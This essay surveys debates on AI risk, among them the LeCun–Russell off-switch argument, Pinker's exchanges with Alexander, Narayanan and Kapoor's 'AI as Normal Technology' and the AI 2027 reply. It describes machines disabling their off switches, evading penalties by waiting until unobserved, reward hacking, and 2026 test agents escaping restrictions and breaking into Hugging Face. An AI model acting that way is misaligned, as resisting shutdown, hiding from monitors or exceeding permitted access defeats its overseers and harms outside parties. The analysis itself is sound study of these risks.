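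AI could make nuclear war more likely if someone used it to forge an order or attack the computers that warn of incoming missiles. It could also leave leaders less time to discover that an alarm is false, which was Bundy's objection to the missile shield of the 1980s. Marcus also described how propaganda could lead, step by step, to nuclear war. All of these dangers depend on people already having nuclear weapons, so governments can reduce the dangers through traditional arms control as well as by restricting AI.

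The feed Chollet describes could threaten humanity's future without killing anyone, because a government that used it to keep every citizen loyal might never fall. But the government would need to control nearly everything people see and hear, and prevent any rival state from outlasting it. The experiments on feeds are a long way from showing that anyone could do that.

Protecting against misuse can also conflict with one way of making AI safe. Bostrom worried about a machine that pursues a goal nobody intended. An obvious remedy is to build a machine that does what its user asks, but that machine would also help a user who is planning an attack. To prevent this, engineers have to build models that refuse some orders, and somebody has to decide which ones.

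## Whether an intelligent machine would want power

Unlike concerns about fraudsters using AI, the superintelligence argument depends on a machine doing great harm without anyone asking it to. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, the best-known skeptics on this point, doubt that a machine would have any reason to. Three premises recur in their writing. The first is that the will to dominate comes from evolution, so a machine will lack it unless somebody puts it in. The second is that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that each suit some problems, so it can't just grow until nothing can resist it. The third is that engineers build in safeguards as they go, because a product that hurts people is a bad product.

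### Horns and orangutans

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Horns help an animal fight, but they don't give it the urge to. In social species, they argued, the drive to dominate evolved because animals of high rank got more food and more mates. LeCun later gave orangutans as evidence, since they are clever and mostly solitary and, he said, show no domination behaviour.

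Pinker had been making the same argument for years. Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* quotes him accusing writers of AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule anybody.

This is a good argument against a machine that wants power for its own sake. It is much weaker against the machine Bostrom describes, which wants power only as a means. LeCun's own example of orangutans shows the difference. They have lost much of their forest to palm-oil planters, who wanted the land and had no urge to dominate them.

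The premise about evolution also fits language models badly. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of ambition, revenge and self-preservation, so a model can pick up these behaviours without having evolved. Training is also a kind of selection, because developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. If grabbing extra resources or dodging a restriction raises the score, training will favour it. This doesn't show that a model will try to take over anything, but the fact that it didn't evolve is no longer much of a reason to rule that out.

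### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a reader objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, whether or not it cared about survival. Stuart Russell joined in, then Yoshua Bengio, Zador and others. That October, The Next Web (2019) reported on the argument, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it.

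Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person will act, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. This requires no hatred or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

In a milder version, the robot can disable its own off switch, which would otherwise stop it one time in ten. The probability that it delivers the coffee is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1.0 if it disables it. If the robot's only objective is a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, disabling the switch raises its expected reward by 0.1, so it disables the switch.

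LeCun replied that only very stupid engineers would leave the objective like that. They would add a safeguard term, in effect a penalty for touching the switch. The robot then disables the switch only if:

chance of being stopped × value of the errand > penalty

Any penalty above 0.1 removes the incentive. Cars without brakes would kill people too, LeCun said, but why would anyone build cars without brakes?

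Russell answered that somebody has to foresee every such penalty and get it right. Suppose the engineers set the penalty at 0.2. The robot behaves well until it works for a nervous owner who stops it three times in ten, or until it gets an errand worth five times as much. Either change makes disabling the switch worthwhile again. The penalty also covers only the switch. The robot could lock the kitchen door, or set off before its owner wakes up, and gain the same 0.1 without any penalty. Richard Mallah, who also took part, thought there were too many caveats to write into an objective one by one.

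LeCun thought engineers would improve designs by trial rather than foresee every problem. Early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and engineers fixed both. In his view, a competent team would keep a way to add terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved. This should be easier than raising a child or regulating a company, because engineers can change the objective directly. He also pointed out that the coffee-fetching robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives. That is true for one cup, but not for an order to keep coffee ready all day. As a last resort, he proposed a second machine built solely to stop the first. Given similar computing power, he said, the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines beat general ones.

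Zador asked why attacking people would be a robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that is not all-powerful would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's point about retaliation is a good one for weak machines, for which obedience may well be the best policy, but it is less reassuring for a machine that gets stronger.

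As an example of correction, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this supported his argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and discovered the mistake afterwards.

I think both readings of the Facebook case are fair, but they lead to different expectations about a stronger machine.

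Trial and error works when each error leaves people able to try again. After one jetliner fails, for example, engineers can still fix the design. Russell worries about a failure in which the machine blocks the repair, since a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to stop people from changing that objective as it has to stop them from switching it off. LeCun considered the discussion premature. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for such machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

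Bengio, trying to find common ground, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, but Russell would not. The remaining 0.1% is worth arguing about because, with eight billion people alive, a one in 1,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of eight million lives. Bengio thought it reasonable to hope for a solution, but he was also concerned that one greedy person might release a dangerous AI, which would not have to be superintelligent.

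### Machines that are unsure, and machines without goals

Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He had worked out the alternative with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where the robot is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose the robot believes an errand has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 20% chance of doing harm worth −30. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 6 = 2. If it leaves the switch to an owner who knows which case is true, the owner stops only the harmful errand and the expected value is 8, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

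The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner wrongly stopped four out of five good errands, the value would fall to 1.6, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The incentive also disappears if the robot becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, that it knows what people want.

Bengio later went further than Russell. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he argued that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, because goals would give them drives, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Since at least 2022, LeCun has favoured nearly the opposite approach, in which a system chooses actions that satisfy explicit objectives, including guardrails fixed by its engineers. For the coffee robot, LeCun would write the penalties carefully, while Bengio would prefer a machine that only predicts what will happen to the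 coffee. Bengio's approach removes the incentive more thoroughly, but customers want machines that can carry out tasks such as fetching coffee.

### How many goals favour power?

The 2019 exchange left out how likely it is that seeking power would be the best plan, given the goals a machine might have. That question matters more than whether a dangerous coffee robot is possible. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner complains that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and says the participants should have been debating this likelihood.

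A simple case shows how one might calculate the share of goals that would give a machine reason to avoid shutdown. A robot can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of nine rooms. If each of the ten outcomes is given a random value, shutting down is best one time in ten, so staying on is best for nine in ten of these random goals. With 99 rooms, it's best for 99 in 100. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

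But developers do not pick goals at random, and staying switched on to reach a room is far less drastic than overthrowing humanity. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence: that power would help agents with many different goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue it. The room example supports the first claim. Supporting the second requires knowing something about the goals that training produces and what an agent would have to risk or give up to gain power.

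*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, presents the argument of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Companies want AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, and such a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's researchers regard this as much the same thing as pursuing a goal, and they think the goal is very likely to be the wrong one. The part about obstacles is persuasive, but a good employee who works around a cancelled flight will still stop when the boss cancels the trip. People can be both persistent and obedient, and nobody can tell from the definition of a goal whether training can reliably combine these traits in a very capable machine.

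### Pinker on intelligence

Pinker made his fullest early statement in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thought the extinction stories were self-refuting because they assume people who are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything before they have tested it. They also assume an AI that can rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

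The second complaint has held up fairly well. Pinker argued that grasping what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and language models are much better at this than the literal-minded machines of the older stories. A current model can infer that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want the Earth converted into them. This doesn't answer Bostrom's point that a machine may understand a wish without being motivated to fulfill it.

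Pinker's first complaint assumes that engineers design a machine's behaviour and can find its faults by testing. He repeated the complaint in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a reply to Émile Torres. He argued that no machine is built to pursue a single goal and that even a Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard. But its designers knew what injuries to guard against, and a food processor does not look for ways around its guard. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had also borrowed Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Russell meant this as a standard for AI researchers to meet, but Pinker used it as if they already met it.

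In 2022 Pinker argued about intelligence with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, in an exchange that began with emails about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recounts that the model's blunders impressed Pinker, Gary Marcus and others more than its abilities did, and that Aaronson and Scott Alexander had the opposite reaction. Pinker objected to the word "superintelligence" because he thought it treated intelligence as a magic power rather than a collection of devices for particular jobs. Aaronson replied that one can set the definition aside and imagine Albert Einstein running thousands of times faster.

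How much that speed would help depends on the work. Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total to five years and about two days. This supports Pinker's view that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. But mathematics requires little waiting, and by October 2026 Alexander could point out that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A machine might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it is superhuman at making new germs or materials.

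### The letters of 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), on the grounds that such events reward "zingers and gotchas". The letter's subtitle begins "The dangers of AI are real", but he stood by his description of most doom scenarios as preposterous. Alexander answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), and in November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). A satirical review, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), covers several of their later points. The main ones were:

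| Subject | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that needs evidence from the world | Each generation of models is better than the last, and nothing shows that progress must stop at the human level |
| Goals | Separate from intelligence, and the builders' choice | Training can produce goals that the builders never intended |
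| Dependence on people | AI needs chips and electricity that people supply, which protects us | People will hand that control over to AI |
| Odds of extinction | "Moods with decimal points" | Somewhere between one in five and one in three |

Alexander's best evidence about intelligence is that abilities rise together. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in each skill. Pinker's forecasts about language models had also been poor. But even if Alexander were entirely right about intelligence, the question of motive would still be open, because a more capable machine might also be better at following instructions.

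Pinker's reply concentrates on the number of things that would have to go wrong. He had complained in 2023, in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who fear extinction pile up "one dubious assumption after another". Now he listed six:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can invent the weapons in these stories.
2. It acquires the goal, or subgoal, of killing everyone.
3. It hides this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
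4. It obtains the means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services and other AI systems.
6. It carries out the plan in a world full of surprises.

Pinker calculates that each step would need a probability of about 82% for the total to reach 30%. The arithmetic is right, but the steps depend on one another. A machine that has managed the first three has already outwitted the experts who were watching it, so it is more likely to succeed at the last three. Someone could reasonably assign 90%, 60%, 70%, 90%, 90% and 95%, in that order, and get 29%. Lowering only the second figure, for motive, from 60% to 5% would reduce the total to about 2.4%. Much of the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander could come from that one step.

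The step is also too narrow, because people could die without any machine aiming to kill them, as orangutans die when they lose what they live on. In Pinker's favour, killing everyone is far harder than killing most people, so anyone who estimates the probability of extinction should give a noticeably higher one for catastrophe.

Pinker's argument about chips and electricity is strong at present, because a machine that killed the people who run power stations would soon stop working. This protection weakens as automation spreads through power stations, mines and chip factories, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate all three. If he is right that people are safe while machines depend on them, that dependence is worth preserving deliberately.

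### The dangers they accept

*Enlightenment Now* treated nuclear war and climate change as serious threats, and AI mainly as an ordinary technology that would put some people out of work. By November 2026 Pinker was complaining that talk of doom distracts people from cyberattacks, biological threats and agents that escape control. His attention has shifted considerably, but his view of what an intelligent machine would want has not changed since 2018. Robbins notes that both Pinker and Alexander want AI regulated and neither wants it banned now. Alexander would limit computing power, and would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research on making them safe fails. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) had already argued that Pinker and AI safety researchers should not be so far apart.

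Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent harm they could afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. For the largest disasters, liability would need to be combined with rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

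LeCun and Zador warned about military uses of AI in their article. In the Facebook exchange, LeCun added that laws sometimes fail to restrain corporations and governments, which he called "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". He has since warned that a few companies could control the systems through which most people get their information, and he wants openly available models partly for that reason. He relies on guardrails, gradual correction and, if necessary, policing by other machines to deal with machines that misbehave. "If it's dangerous, we won't build it," he said in a 2023 debate with Bengio, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. That assurance is hard to reconcile with his remark about corporations, since corporations are building AI. There is no sign that he has changed his mind about whether an intelligent machine would want power.

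### What disobedient models tell us

AI models have since resisted or evaded instructions, both in tests and in the incidents of 2026. These cases count against the strongest version of what Pinker and LeCun believed, because the models were not products of evolution and had competent engineers, yet their safeguards still sometimes failed.

They are much weaker evidence of a desire for power. Typically, a model gets around an instruction or restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. The coffee robot does the same, and the behaviour may end with the task, as LeCun said the robot's would. Some cases may be imitation, since models have read many stories about disobedient machines. In others, the model may have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Researchers can separate these explanations to some extent by stating the priority plainly, changing the task, or offering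 the model resources that don't help with it. A model that repeatedly took useless resources, even when this hurt its work on the task, would look more like Pinker's alpha male, which Bostrom's argument never predicted.

The same cases complicate LeCun's hope of correcting machines by trial, because a penalty works only when somebody notices the offence. Suppose the coffee robot's penalty for disabling its switch is 0.2, but its owner detects this only 40% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.08, less than the 0.1 the robot gains. Engineers can raise the penalty or watch more closely, but if the robot can tell when they are watching, it can wait until they stop before disabling the switch.

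## AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who examined AI in the 2024 elections, think people can stay safe without knowing what an intelligent machine would want, as long as they limit how much power machines get. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, by contrast, focus on what such a machine would want. Narayanan and Kapoor came to their view after years of criticising AI products that did not work. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their makers' control, they published an account of what they had got wrong.

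### From snake oil to a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, was about products that don't do what their sellers promise. They criticized most harshly the software meant to predict what a person will do, such as commit a crime or quit a job. One of their examples was a contest in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of facts about each family. The best entries did little better than a simple formula with four inputs. The book also had a chapter on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, and over the next year they turned their answer into a general theory.

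The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the theory in April 2025 as an essay, "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades and think people and institutions can stay in charge of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is minor.

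The word "normal" has still drawn criticism. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation", and Audrey Watters, a critic of AI in education, rejected it in a talk (Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and asked readers not to take them for AI skeptics. They are skeptics in this report's narrow sense, because they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. In the same guide they renamed their newsletter, previously AI Snake Oil, and explained that they were shifting their focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future, though their view of extinction risk had not changed.

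### Three speeds

Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build applications with it, and people and organisations adopt the applications, often after reorganising their work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that invention has become fast, but they expect application development and adoption to stay slow.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line. Generative AI seemed to be spreading faster, since 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024, but they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

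AI applications develop slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself in hours to play chess better than any person, because it could lose any number of practice games without harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its good test results came partly from cases that doctors had already identified.

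Suppose a medical method takes two years to invent, five to become a product that hospitals trust, and fifteen to spread. AI that invented methods ten times faster would cut the total from 22 years to about 20. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than most people about AI that improves itself. The calculation assumes that AI can't also speed up product development and adoption, and it doesn't cover harms that can happen without hospitals adopting anything.

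### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them far more power. The two treat AI as another tool, so they compare AI alone with people who use it. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus found that the best programs did about as well as professional forecasters.

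Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine has to become capable, then gain power, before people can lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable machine from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means getting the machine to pursue what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on keeping power from the machine. They borrow methods from computer security and engineering: giving a program access only to what its job requires, halting it automatically when it crosses a limit, making its actions reversible, and having people monitor and audit it. They expect such supervision to become a large part of many jobs. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

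Human supervision is the weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's plan. They admit that in chess a person can hardly improve on the machine's move, and that someone who must approve every decision may end up approving without real scrutiny. Their plan works if people in most fields, unlike in chess, can still improve on the machine's decisions.

### A remedy for each danger

Since they see no single problem called AI risk, they propose no single solution.

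The companies that build and run AI should be responsible for preventing accidents. Customers will often punish a careless company, and regulators should step in where customers don't.

**Arms races.** Steamboat and mine owners once competed by cutting corners on safety, and regulation stopped them by making them pay for the damage. Waymo, the careful company among self-driving car makers, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Social media companies escaped the pressure to be safe because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that each industry needs its own rules. Their essay leaves out military AI, which is a large omission in an account of arms races.

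A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, so training it to refuse will block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse where attacks are carried out, with email filters and safer browsers to counter fraud, and checks on buyers of dangerous biological materials to counter bioweapons.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Research is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war. In response to the paperclip maximizer scenario, the paper argues that organisations try machines out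 on small jobs first. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. A deceptive machine might behave well until it had power, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem that AI itself would help to solve.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic risks. Their view here is close to that of Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, though they expect more good from AI than either does.

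### Why they prefer resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep working through a shock. A resilient policy prepares for trouble in advance without depending on predicting exactly what will go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone may download.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcing it would require increasingly intrusive government. It also argues that the policy would do damage while it lasted. A few companies would gain even more power, outside researchers would lose the access they need to study safety, and everybody would depend on the same few models. Such dependence lets one flaw affect many users, as in the 2000s, when computer worms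 spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The paper also objects on principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of the chance of extinction rest on neither past cases nor a precise model.

Two hypothetical cases show why one camp wants more AI developers and the other wants fewer. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on AI, and any model has a 10% chance of a disastrous fault this year. If they all use one model, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 fail together. If they split equally among ten models with unrelated faults, the average number of failures is still 100, but the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. Now suppose each developer of advanced AI has a 1% chance of building a machine that permanently escapes control. The chance that at least one does so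 is 1% with one developer and nearly 10% with ten. Having more developers helps in the first case because people can recover from a partial failure, but it raises the risk in the second because a single failure is permanent.

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes superintelligent, including early-warning systems, duties to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that openly available models and competition between developers would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and to be ready to change course, but they don't really explain how anyone would recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

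The essay *AI is not normal technology* calls the normal-technology view of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong". It allows that the view's policy conclusions may still be correct, because a country should not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### The reply from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence soon follows. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, Pinker's opponent in the letters of 2026. That summer, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answered Narayanan and Kapoor on six points.

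The first was slow adoption. The AI 2027 team thinks the boldest users set the pace. They cited one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that adoption statistics like these count people who use AI once a month along with people who use it all day. The team's much better argument is that their scenario needs only three eager adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. The 2025 essay offers little to counter this.

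They disputed the idea of natural speed limits by pointing out that a teenager can learn to drive in 10 or 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars took decades because current AI learns inefficiently from experience, and it may not always do so. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager already has sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving, but it does show that learning to drive need not take two decades. They also denied that their scenario requires a sudden leap, and argued that gradual change can still be dangerous, just as Mount Everest is dangerous to ski down even though its slope is continuous.

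Alexander and other critics answered the claim that superintelligence is incoherent with a joke paper that uses similar arguments to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. "Size" is also vague, since it can mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. This answers the objection about definitions, but not the claim about what people can do with help from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had mistaken that claim for one about human biology.

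The AI 2027 authors agreed that monitoring and restricted access would help control machines near the human level, mainly by buying time. For more capable machines, they compared the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with good computer security still has to worry that an employee is working for the enemy.

Critics were most effective when they challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's category of "speculative" risk. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry that AI might erode social trust, though no one has a precise model of how that would happen. In early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to be worth much concern. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their category is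 about whether the true risk might be zero. That is a fair distinction but a poor reason to wait. A hiker who thinks there is an even chance that a bridge is rotten is also uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and she should still stay off it until she has checked.

Finally, the AI 2027 team rejected the view that preparation can wait because a danger may be decades away, and cited antibiotic resistance and climate change as examples of the harm delay can do. The dispute was narrowing by this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor want some precautions now, and their critics described them as "maybe 75% allies".

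The 2025 essay hardly mentions the biggest disagreement, which is over AI that improves itself. AI 2027 predicts that AI will improve itself until every estimate of its limits is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the obstacles lie outside the AI, in experiments, institutions and law, so a better design won't remove them. They added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make this more likely.

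### What the two sides signed together

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams attended a workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which listed eleven points of agreement. The magazine Asterisk published it that November.

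Much of the list depends on "strong AGI", which the signatories define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and cheaper. Until it exists, even the signatories from AI 2027 expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years. They doubt this will happen, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the world and could not be developed entirely in a laboratory. The three signatories from AI 2027 gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

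Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also agreed that AI would not independently discover new science before 2029. That prediction already looks too cautious, at least in mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI 2027 authors that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI must not control critical systems. Both groups wanted independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and an end to secrecy about rapid gains in ability. The remaining dispute was about what happens later. The AI 2027 authors expect other kinds of control to fail as machines become superhuman, so they consider alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as one useful method among several.

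### The revisions of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got around their restrictions during testing. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety researchers mostly saw these incidents as a failure of alignment, while security specialists thought the companies had skipped basic precautions.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is "not a solved problem" and will need new research. A year earlier, they had said that control required no scientific breakthroughs and did not seem very difficult. They are still optimistic, but their optimism now depends on people investing enough. This is a change of belief, and they acknowledge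 three specific mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most damaging admission is that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, because their 2025 guide had summed up the theory as one in which risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Slow adoption does not protect outsiders from an agent that attacks them before its release. Their answer to the paperclip story relied on early tests to expose badly behaved machines. The tests of 2026 did expose them, but the machines attacked real companies in the process.

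They had also been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, a mistake they could have avoided by applying their own theory. They had explained in 2025 that companies neglect safety when the harm falls on others, as it clearly does when a company's agents break into another firm's computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's third mistake was to underplay jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder. As a result, they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Hacking is more like AlphaZero's chess than like driving, because a program can practise on copies of real software, usually learns at once whether it has got in, and hurts no one when it fails. The limit that held back self-driving cars therefore barely applies. In 2025 they expected AI to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that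 agents will tip the balance towards attackers, and they want urgent action without waiting for certainty.

They therefore propose making AI companies liable for what their agents do, funding research on control, turning the results into tools that companies can easily use, and setting standards for how AI companies run themselves. They still think an extra dollar does more good when spent on control than on alignment. They also still prefer defences against particular dangers to a general defence against rogue AI, but their list of dangers now includes military AI, which they left out in 2025.

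### How much of the theory is left

A break-in during testing leaves the economic half of the argument mostly untouched, because it has no bearing on how soon hospitals or law firms will reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a reader could accept their account of slow adoption without accepting their views on safety. Other evidence might affect the economic argument. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reported that Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents now complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day, which is impressive but not quite the test he set.

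The safety argument in "AI as Normal Technology" has lost its main grounds for reassurance. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that danger would arise only with deployment and that companies had good reasons to be careful. Without those two claims, the case for controlling what AI systems can access is as strong as before, but nobody can assume that such control will happen by itself. Their case against nonproliferation is also weaker in one respect, since they now admit that defenders may not keep their advantage in cybersecurity.

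Kapoor and Narayanan most want to keep the "continuity hypothesis", that warning signs come before serious harm. Rodney Brooks had made a similar prediction in 2017. The agents of 2026 were bad at hiding their traces and far from able to cause a catastrophe, and the public reacted fiercely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) supports the first part, at least in that it treats three of the incidents as a foreseen risk. It also asks whether the leading companies have crossed a shared threshold of ability, in which case one company's warning applies to all.

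There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the hypothesis. First, people can count only the incidents they detect, so the record is full of clumsy agents partly because they are easier to catch. Second, a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If agents would need eight times their present ability to do serious harm, people have two years to respond if ability doubles every eight months, but only one if it doubles every four. Jaggedness makes this worse, because the skill that matters may be improving much faster than AI as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves leave open whether the outcry of 2026 will change what companies do.

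## Failures that both sides came to study

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 failed in ways that researchers had described ten years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) restated worries that people had mostly raised about superintelligence as faults of ordinary machine learning. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google at the time, and Amodei now runs Anthropic.

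Their subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five research problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the owners can't check every decision, so from a few answers the robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
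- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mops, but it must never try a wet one in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

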